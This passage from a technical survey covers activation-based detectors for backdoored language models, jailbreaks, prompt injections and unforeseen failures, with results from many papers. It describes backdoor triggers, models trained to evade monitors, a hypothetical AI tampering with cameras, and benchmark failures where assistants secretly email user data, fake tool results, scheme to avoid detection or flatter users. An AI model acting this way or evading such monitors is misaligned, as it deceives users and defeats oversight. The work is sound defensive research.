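*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by first estimating the mean and covariance of the clean data with methods that resist contamination. It then rescales the activations so that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the wide axis now has a variance of 1 and the narrow axis has a variance of 3.7, so the poison is visible along the narrow axis.

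The defender needs a robust estimate of the covariance, because rescaling with the covariance of all the data, poison included, gives every direction a variance of 1, so none stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs cases in which filtering without a robust estimate fails to lower the share of poison.

Researchers still adapt these methods. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies spectral signatures to models that many parties train together, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code. In the code study, poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for every attack to reach a 100% success rate.

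### The diamond and the cameras

Chen and colleagues' idea of "the same output for a different reason" also applies without an attacker. Paul Christiano proposed a general version, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond in a vault that people can see only through cameras. In every training case, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Later, the system may choose a plan after which the cameras show the diamond because they have been tampered with. The pictures look the same in both cases, so people who judge only by them would approve this plan too.

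Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell these cases apart by examining the model's internal processing. The defender starts with trusted examples in which the model produced its output for the normal reason, then checks whether a new output has the same kind of cause, without needing to understand either cause fully. Backdoors are a convenient test because researchers know which inputs activate the unusual process.

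Distance between activations is only a proxy for a difference in causes. Suppose a network outputs "diamond visible" when the sum of two internal numbers reaches 1. The first number is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and the second is 1 if the cameras receive a fake picture. At the layer that computes the sum, the real case and the fake one have the same activation, so no distance measured there can separate them. An earlier layer contains both numbers, but it may also represent the lighting, the time of day and other details that don't affect the output. A distance measured at that layer can flag an input for unusual lighting, even if the model produced its output for the normal reason.

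### Alice, Bob and faulty rules

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and Belrose of EleutherAI and Chakraborty of the University of California Santa Cruz tested whether activation distances work as a stand-in. They fine-tuned two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on simple questions about arithmetic, cities, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from an "Alice" group, and to apply a faulty rule if it contained a name from a "Bob" group. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway. In one version of the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

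The researchers fitted their detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice names. They tested them on the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice names as normal data and twelve Bob names as anomalies. This setup resembles the diamond problem, because people can check easy cases but need the detector for hard ones.

An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could score well by recognizing the name. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that detectors owed some of their earlier success to the names rather than to the model's reasoning.

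With the new names, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Results varied greatly between tasks. The table gives the best detector's score and the average over many detectors, including some that don't use activation distance.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
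| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The other arithmetic tasks gave similar results to addition. Outside arithmetic, most of Llama's scores were close to chance. An engineer wouldn't know in advance which detector would be best, so the averages are more realistic than the best scores.

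Not all of the poor results were due to the detectors. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres and science questions, so there was little unusual behaviour to detect. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so hard statements could look unusual whichever name appeared in them. But detection was also poor for populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rules.

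The detectors worked even when the faulty rule gave the right answer. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ. This is encouraging because tampered cameras also produce normal-looking output. However, the two groups had different kinds of names, so a detector could be responding to the model's representation of the speaker rather than to its use of the faulty rule.

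### Changing the score or changing the evidence

Johnston and colleagues tried several other scores on the same activations, but this made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of a count of newly active sparse-autoencoder features. On Llama, that count and a Mahalanobis distance computed after a normalising flow both had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the ordinary distance. The relative Mahalanobis distance did worse in preliminary tests.

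Replacing activations with attribution scores changed the results more. These scores estimate how much the answer would change if a given attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) produced a different output, such as its average. They measure which parts of the model affected the answer, not only what those parts computed. The results from attributions had a correlation of only 0.60 with those from Mahalanobis distance. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. On sentiment, it scored 0.658 on activations and 0.432 on attributions, so neither was always better. Simply combining the two gave no overall improvement.

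Access to a batch of unlabelled test inputs also helped. The researchers adapted the score from *SPECTRE*, using the trusted data's covariance to look for directions in which the test inputs varied more than expected. This raised average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The method needs enough anomalies in the batch to create extra variance, so it may not detect the first one.

### Functional attribution

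*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses losses instead of activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's parameters and measures how each one affects the loss on each input. The loss is high when the model gives its original answer a low probability. If a new input relies on the same internal mechanisms as trusted inputs, its loss should rise and fall with theirs.

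The procedure is as follows:

1. Move the parameters in small, partly random steps that stay close to their trained values.
2. After each step, record the losses on the new input and on every trusted input.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
4. Average these correlations and flag the input if the average is low.

As an anomaly score, this is

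$$S(x) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell_i(w),\, \ell_x(w)\big),$$

where w stands for the changed parameters, ℓ_i is the loss on trusted input i, and ℓ_x is the loss on the new one. Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after three steps. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0.

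In theory, a backdoor must avoid the parameter directions that strongly affect normal answers, because changing them would harm ordinary performance and make the backdoor easy to find. Changes in the remaining directions can affect triggered inputs without affecting clean ones. In a toy network with about 12,500 parameters, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the gradient for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones. But the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed was only 1.15, so the network supports the theory by a small margin.

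Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models that answer normally until a trigger makes them reply with a hostile sentence. One trigger was a fixed codeword, and another was a biography describing the user as a software engineer, which requires the model to work out the user's job. The table gives AUROC for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The TED detector tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change through the layers.

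| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Codeword, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Codeword, with training to evade Mahalanobis detection | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Every detector had the same trusted data, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The software-engineer result is the most informative, because activations that represent an ordinary profession may be normal even when the model's response to them is unusual. The figures exclude triggered prompts that failed to produce the hostile reply, so they measure detection only in cases where the backdoor worked.

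The researchers rated defences against image backdoors on a scale where 0.5 means no improvement and 1 means a complete defence with no loss of accuracy. Their best method for single inputs averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.833 for the best competing method. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose each run-time detector's threshold to maximise its rating on the test. None of the seven competing methods measured activation distance, so the comparison doesn't show how well a Mahalanobis detector would have performed.

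Functional attribution doesn't beat distance on every kind of anomaly. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it scored 0.865 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.906 for nearest neighbours. A model may process a new kind of object in much the same way as a familiar one, so this result is compatible with functional attribution being better at detecting backdoors.

The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition questions, but this was an easier test than Johnston and colleagues' because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult and the method scored the test inputs by comparing them all with one another. The result therefore does not show whether the method generalises from easy questions to hard ones.

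The main practical problem is speed. The method took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. But the second stage can't catch anomalous inputs that the first one misses. With an AUROC of 0.554 on the software-engineer backdoor, a Mahalanobis detector would have to send most normal prompts to the second stage to catch most of the triggered ones.

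### Changes from layer to layer

A cheaper alternative is to measure what each layer adds instead of its whole activation. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun calculate the change

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell,$$

where h_ℓ is the activation of layer ℓ at the prompt's last token. To see why this might help, suppose one number in the activation normally averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the next layer normally adds 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the layer adds 2 instead, the number itself moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation, but the change is ten standard deviations from normal.

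For each layer, the detector measures how far δ_ℓ lies from its normal mean, scaling each component by its own standard deviation. This ignores correlations between components, which 200 normal prompts would be far too few to estimate well. The detector then uses a second Gaussian to combine the layer scores and blocks the reply if the combined score is too high. This happens before the model writes anything and adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

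Min and colleagues tested seven ways of planting two behaviours, unwarranted refusals and negative replies, in each of four language models. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that still produced the planted behaviour. The defence CleanGen compares the model's tokens with those of a clean reference model, and fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples.

| Model | Layer changes | Layer changes, failed models left out | CleanGen | Fine-tuning | False alarms, layer changes |
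|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 12.3% | 99.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | not tested | not tested | 15.7% |

The failed models are one version of Llama and one of Qwen2.5-14B, in which about 77% of triggered prompts passed the detector. The researchers exclude them from the main averages because these models also showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts. That is a reasonable distinction, since ordinary testing might expose such a model, but a user who relied only on the detector would get the higher failure rates. (The CleanGen, fine-tuning and false-alarm figures for Llama leave out the failed model too.)

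The detector performs well for a method that needs neither a clean reference model nor examples of the trigger. A serious drawback is that it blocks about one normal prompt in seven, above the 10% target. The 200 normal prompts must also come from the intended use, because a general set of instructions didn't work for email or programming tasks.

It's less clear how much the layer changes themselves contribute. Among 16 signals tested on Llama, they separated triggered from clean prompts best, but none of the five other defences in the main comparison applied a Mahalanobis distance to ordinary activations. Using every layer clearly helped on Qwen2.5-7B, where a version that monitored only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered prompts. On Gemma, the single-layer version did slightly better than the full version, missing only 0.1%.

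An attacker can also train a model so that triggered inputs produce normal-looking activations. Min and colleagues trained three Llama backdoors to evade their detector. With the strongest version of this training, the detector missed 76.5% of triggered prompts for one backdoor, 16.5% for another and 4.0% for the third.

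## Jailbreaks, harmful prompts and unforeseen failures in language models

A language model with no planted backdoor can still give a harmful answer when a user disguises the request, or misbehave in ways its developer never thought to test. Distance detectors are attractive for these problems because they don't need examples of the failure. But adapting them to conversations involves choices that mostly don't arise with image classifiers.

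### Classes, tokens and the meaning of normal

A chat model has no classes by which to divide its reference set into clusters, so the engineer has to fit one Gaussian to all normal text, or perhaps one to harmless text and another to harmful text.

Conversations also vary in length, so the activations of many tokens must be reduced to a single vector. Feng and colleagues compared three ways of doing this for a monitor that adds Mahalanobis distance to a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the average share of unsafe conversations flagged at a 1% false alarm rate. The guard model alone flagged 38.8%.

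| Source of the activations | Mean over tokens | Largest value over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Most of the benefit depends on using the guard model's last token. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the guard model's training, which acts directly on that token. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) found that averaging over tokens instead made their detector flag over 80% of harmless text on two models, but worked slightly better than the last token for images on one of them.

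The hardest choice is what to include in the reference set. Normal use of a chatbot includes poems, computer code and worried questions about poisons, in many languages. Any kind of normal use that the engineer leaves out may later look like an attack.

### From unknown intents to strange requests

Early work on text still relied on known classes. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned language models to recognise what a chatbot user wants, such as a weather forecast, and measured the distance from each input to the nearest known intent. On a dataset with 150 intents, this distance reached an AUROC of 0.984 and an FPR95 of 7.3% with RoBERTa, compared with 0.971 and 12.5% for softmax confidence. With BERT, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.973, about the same as the 0.969 that SNGP had reached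 with its special training.

Many of the errors were near-OOD cases. For example, the known intents included sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted requests to read them. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance also performs poorly when reference examples are scarce, and proposes a shrinkage estimate of the covariance.

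In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used distance from the activation manifold to detect strange or harmful requests. They saw this as a less supervised alternative to listing approved topics or known bad behaviour. Detection improved with model size, and the middle layers worked best in large models.

### Distance from harmless text alone

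The simplest detector design for a chat model, used by Feng and colleagues, fits a single Gaussian to the activations of safe conversations and flags any conversation whose activations lie too far from it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* used the same design on altered models, with trusted prompts as the reference set. Engineers don't have to guess what an attack will look like, but the detector can't distinguish harmful unfamiliar conversations from harmless ones.

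### Contrasting harmless and harmful text

A contrastive detector also uses harmful examples. If d_B and d_M are the squared Mahalanobis distances to the benign and malicious reference sets, the anomaly score is

$$S(x) = d_B(x) - d_M(x).$$

An input scores high if it is far from harmless text and close to harmful text. Suppose activations have two coordinates. Harmless text centres on (0, 0) and harmful text on (10, 0), and both have a variance of 1 in every direction. The last column gives the distance to the nearer set, which *AdaptiveGuard* uses as its score.

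| Input | Activation | Distance to harmless text | Contrastive score | Distance to the nearer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | (0, 0) | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Plain harmful request | (10, 0) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Disguised harmful request | (7, 6) | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| Harmless request in a rare language | (0, 8) | 64 | −100 | 64 |
| New kind of failure | (1, 8) | 65 | −80 | 65 |

The thresholds for 1% false alarms are about 9.2 in the first and third score columns and −53.5 in the second. At these thresholds, distance from harmless text flags everything except the ordinary request. The contrastive score correctly passes the rare language but also misses the new failure. Its formula here reduces to 20z₁ − 100, so the second coordinate has no effect. Whenever the two Gaussians share a covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel and the score is a linear classifier. A contrastive detector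 may therefore, like other supervised methods, miss a new failure that differs from harmless text in a direction the harmful examples don't reveal.

SALLIE uses nearest neighbours instead of Gaussians. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the reference activations closest in direction to the new input's activation and computes the share that come from malicious inputs. The final score is the average of these shares. If four layers give shares of 1/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 4/5, the score is 0.6, just below the threshold of 0.65 for text on the model Phi-3.5.

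Azov and colleagues used about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious reference inputs, including prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions. They set thresholds to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data, then tested on data from other sources. The table gives their results for text. RCS is another contrastive method that uses nearest neighbours, and HiddenDetect compares activations with a direction associated with refusal. PIShield detects prompt injections with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations.

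| Detector | Recall, jailbreaks | Recall, injections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 80% | 75% | 6% |
| RCS on Phi-3.5 | 83% | 100% | 32% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 30% | 2% |
| PIShield | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as judge | 93% | 99% | 0% |

Recall alone is misleading because the false alarm rates vary so much. PIShield caught nearly every attack but also flagged every harmless text. Even SALLIE's false alarm rate on Gemma 3 was 60 times the target, so a threshold that works on one collection of harmless text may fail on another. The language model that read the prompts did best overall, though it takes more computation than distance calculations. The average results also hid SALLIE's failure with Gemma 3 on one source of text rendered as images, where it missed all 140 injections, although it caught all of them with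 Phi-3.5.

### Following the answer as the model writes it

A disguised request may look harmless at first, but the model has to decode its real meaning to answer it. *TrajGuard* therefore measures distance while the model generates its reply. In its tests, the activations for jailbreak prompts often started among those for harmless prompts, then drifted towards the harmful region as the reply progressed.

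To prepare, the engineer chooses eight layers and fits a benign and a malicious Gaussian at each, using 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. As the model writes, the program does the following:

1. Compute the contrastive score of each new token at each layer.
2. Average the scores over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the layers.
3. Smooth the result by mixing it with the previous score.
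4. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and ask a language model whether the conversation is harmful.
5. Stop the reply if the answer is yes. Otherwise reset the score and continue.

The researchers tested this on 100 harmful requests and twelve kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average share of attacks that still produced a harmful reply. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are guard models.

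| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The comparison favored TrajGuard because it used both the prompt and the reply, while the guard models received only the prompt. This matters most for requests written in a cipher, against which Llama Guard 3 had no effect. Qwen3Guard still performed nearly as well as TrajGuard on most models and slightly better on Mistral.

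Much of TrajGuard's precision comes from the judge in step 4. On Vicuna, the false alarm rate on harmless prompts rose by 1.0 percentage point with the judge and by 18.4 points without it. TrajGuard called the judge 0.06 times per ordinary request, but 0.47 times per request on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, with no distance detector, gave the same false alarm rate but added about 750 milliseconds per reply instead of 190. That comparison didn't measure the share of jailbreaks caught, so it shows that the distance detector saves time but not whether it improves recall.

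A detector that waits for the reply also lets the model write some of it before it flags a jailbreak. TrajGuard usually stopped jailbreaks after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 on average for those that wrapped the request in nested fiction.

### Comparing neighbours from layer to layer

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, follows the prompt through the layers instead of following the reply. It needs 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts, but no jailbreaks. For each prompt, the program does the following:

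1. At every layer, sort all 1,600 reference prompts by the distance of their last-token activation from the new one.
2. Find the ten nearest benign prompts and average their positions in this list.
3. Collect these averages, one per layer, into a list.
4. Score how unusual the list is among those of benign prompts.

Suppose we use three benign neighbours instead of ten, and the six nearest reference prompts at some layer are, in order, malicious, malicious, benign, malicious, benign and benign. The benign prompts are in positions 3, 5 and 6, which average 4.67. If the three nearest were all benign, the average would be 2. Because the method uses only the order of the distances, multiplying them all by the same factor does not change the average.

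Step 4 uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. According to Zhang and colleagues, jailbreaks tend to move between malicious and benign neighbours as they pass through the layers, while ordinary prompts stay near benign ones.

The detector's average AUROC across ten kinds of jailbreak ranged from 0.923 to 0.953 on four language models. The next best method, which uses a GPT model to judge the request, averaged 0.837 to 0.855. HSF, a small supervised classifier that uses the last layer's activations, averaged 0.631 to 0.808.

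The difference was larger on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. With thresholds set for about 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured the following on Llama 2 7B:

| Detector | Recall | False alarms on alarming but harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 95% | 2% |
| GPT judge | 99% | 55% |
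| HSF | 38% | 32% |

The reference set helps the result in the first row, because 200 of its 800 benign prompts came from the same benchmark as the alarming test prompts. With similar examples, the false alarm rate fell to 26% for the GPT judge and 27% for HSF, so the reference set explains only part of the difference.

The design also extends to models that accept images. It averaged 0.940 and 0.924 on two of them, compared with 0.627 and 0.593 for JailDAM, which uses only harmless inputs and a reconstruction error.

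### Measuring only what relates to refusal

The detectors so far use whole activations or distances between them. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the method in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), first reduces the activation to a few numbers. It builds on the finding that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Subtracting the mean activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones gives an estimate of this direction.

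RTV measures the angle between this direction and the activation at each of the last five tokens in three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It fits one Gaussian to these numbers for 100 harmless prompts and another for 100 harmful ones, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group. A plainly harmful request therefore counts as normal, and the system relies on the model to refuse it.

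Using only 15 dimensions makes a large deviation in one direction easier to detect, because the squared distance varies less among normal inputs. Its standard deviation is about 5.5, compared with about 90 for 4,096 dimensions. But RTV can't detect anything that leaves these 15 numbers unchanged.

On Llama 3 8B, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 prompts from an attack that the researchers had built to defeat an earlier detector. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 81% of them. These figures are favourable to RTV because Derya and Sunar designed it after studying how those prompts affect the model. On nine standard attacks, RTV caught every example of five and 96% of a sixth, but only 88% of GCG prompts, which end in optimised strings of odd text, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite requests in natural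 prose, and Derya and Sunar suggest that the resulting activations are inherently close to those of harmless prompts.

When the attacker knew the detector, at most 7% of prompts both got past RTV and produced a harmful reply. For Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the highest figure on Llama 2 was 19%. These are good results, but the teams that built the detectors also designed the attacks. Outsiders may find stronger ones, as they did for image detectors.

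### Failures that nobody trained for

Most of these tests concern jailbreaks, which developers already know about. Testing a monitor on unforeseen failures is harder because commercial guard models are trained on large collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues solve this with MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark with a restricted training set. Researchers train their own guard models on this set and test them on failures it excludes.

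The guard model's training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from an older dataset of requests to an assistant, and a language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harm. A second set has 533,620 general examples of following instructions. The seven test sets contain failures of the following kinds:

- Jailbreaks, such as requests in code.
- Missing tools: the assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent function worked.
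- Hidden tool use: the assistant secretly takes an action, such as emailing a user's data to a stranger.
- Insecure code: the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- Scheming: the assistant's reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe.
- Controlling: the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions.

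The first four failures have unusual prompts. The last three have ordinary prompts from the same source as the training data, and only the replies are unusual. Feng and colleagues used a language model to check whether the excluded behaviours had leaked into the training data. It flagged at most 7.8% of sampled conversations, and usually under 1%, but they attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. The failures may still appear in the pre-training data, so they may be new only to the safety training.

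To combine a guard model with a distance, Feng and colleagues add the scores:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so unseen failures don't influence the choice. They also tried perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, using a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The table gives recall at a 1% false alarm rate with Gemma 2 9B.

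| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
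| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar conversations. Over the seven unseen kinds alone, the guard model's recall is 31.3%. Adding Mahalanobis distance raises it to 38.1%, and using both additions raises it to 39.2%, so the combined monitor still misses about three in five unforeseen failures.

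The size of the gain also depends on the threshold. At a 0.5% false alarm rate, Mahalanobis distance raised the eight-set average only from 33.7% to 34.9%, while at 2% it raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. (The same comparison gives 43.1% at a 1% rate, not 44.8%, so the exact gain is uncertain.)

Every method caught less than 20% of each kind of tool deception and of the insecure code. The best result was 14.7% on hidden tool use, from a language model that scored conversations against written rules. Perplexity does badly because it averages over all the tokens, and a false claim that a playlist exists takes up only a few of them. Feng and colleagues suspect that Mahalanobis distance does badly because of feature collapse in the guard model.

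Larger models did better in the Qwen2.5 family. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and both additions averaged 36.7%, about the same as the 36.0% for a guard model with 32 billion parameters and no additions. In the Gemma family, recall with both additions fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion, perhaps because the researchers trained every size with the same settings.

### What false alarms cost, and who pays

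Adding Mahalanobis distance to the guard model caused false alarms on 98.4% of MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations, compared with 10.9% when perplexity was added instead. If 1% of a service's harmless conversations were in Swahili, and the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged them at this rate and 1% of the rest, Swahili speakers would account for about half of all false alarms, even though the overall rate would be only 2%. If the service blocked flagged replies, it would be practically unusable for them.

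Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut this rate to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. Even a few examples can have a large effect because they widen the Gaussian in their direction. If a group makes up a share p of the reference set, the squared distance of its mean is at most (1 − p)/p. With 20 conversations out of 40,000, for example, the distance is at most about 45, below the typical range of 50 to 100.

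This makes the detector easy to correct, but someone has to notice the problem first and find a reviewer who reads Swahili. Until then, the users who least resemble those in the reference set get the worst service. Even the corrected false alarm rate is over seven times the 1% that other users face. The same may happen with dialects, unusual professions and new uses of the product, so the detector will keep needing corrections. Engineers should therefore measure false alarms separately for each language and group of users, since a low overall rate can hide a very high rate for one group.

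Adding examples can also weaken the detector, because a wider Gaussian makes harmful conversations in Swahili look more normal too. MOOD doesn't test for these. If reviewers mistakenly approve 20 similar attacks, later ones may also look normal and pass.

### Distance compared with supervised monitors

For known kinds of harm, supervised training is the better choice. The guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations in MOOD, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised this by only half a percentage point. A distance detector helps more when the harm is new, but more varied training data can also make supervised monitors better at catching new harm.

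Feng and colleagues tested this by training a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the usual data plus six of the seven kinds of failure, then testing it on the seventh. They repeated this with each kind held out in turn.

| Unseen kind | Guard model with Mahalanobis | Guard model trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 8.5% | 40.7% |
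| Insecure code | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Average | 38.1% | 51.8% |

In these results, more varied training gave a larger gain on average than distance did, although Feng and colleagues rightly conclude that varied data don't reliably solve the problem. Part of the gain comes from similarity between test sets, since a model trained on one kind of tool deception has an obvious advantage on the other. But no other test set in the benchmark is that similar to scheming, and recall on scheming still rose from 37.1% for the original guard model to 81.6%. Distance did slightly better on jailbreaks, and neither approach worked on insecure code.

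An engineer can add the distance to a guard model that is already running, since it takes little extra computation and needs no labels beyond a set of safe conversations. Training several guard models is less useful. An ensemble of five averaged 37.1% over the eight test sets, slightly worse than a single model, because its members made nearly the same mistakes.

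## Measuring a detector and what its scores mean in use

Many of the language-model tests report recall at a 1% false alarm rate, which is closer to practical use than AUROC. But where harmful conversations are rare, even that rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

### Same AUROC, different recall

AUROC averages recall over every possible false alarm rate, including rates such as 30% or 60% that are too high for any service. Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC but very different recall at the false alarm rates an engineer would choose.

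Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of anomalies at a low false alarm rate. Suppose detector A scores 80% of anomalies above every normal input and gives the other 20% the same distribution of scores as normal inputs. The first group scores higher in every comparison with a normal input and the second group in half of them, so AUROC is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Detector B gives all anomalies the same distribution of scores as the top fifth of normal inputs. An anomaly then scores above the lower four-fifths of normal inputs and, on average, half of the top fifth, which also gives 0.9. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, A catches about 80% of anomalies and B catches 0.5%, because only one in 200 of the top fifth of normal inputs is in the top 0.1%.

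FPR95 distinguishes A from B, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose detector C gives 81% of anomalies scores distributed like those of the top-scoring 5% of normal inputs, and gives the other 19% scores distributed like those of the remaining normal inputs. C has the same FPR95 as A but misses almost all anomalies at a strict threshold.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
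|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 19% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 0.90 | 75% | 5% | 0.5% |
| C | 0.88 | 19% | 16% | 1.6% |

FPR95 is also measured at a very loose threshold. Accepting 95% of normal inputs means flagging one in twenty of them, so a chat service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 50,000 false alarms.

Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous) over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test set. If half the test inputs are anomalous, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.83. If one in 10,000 is anomalous, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.0005. The measure therefore reveals B's weakness only when anomalies are about as rare in the test set as in real traffic.

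Real detectors show the same gap between AUROC and recall. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear classifiers on language-model activations to recognise harmful prompts. One classifier, for Mistral 7B, had an AUROC of 0.917 but caught only 39.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate.

### From recall to precision

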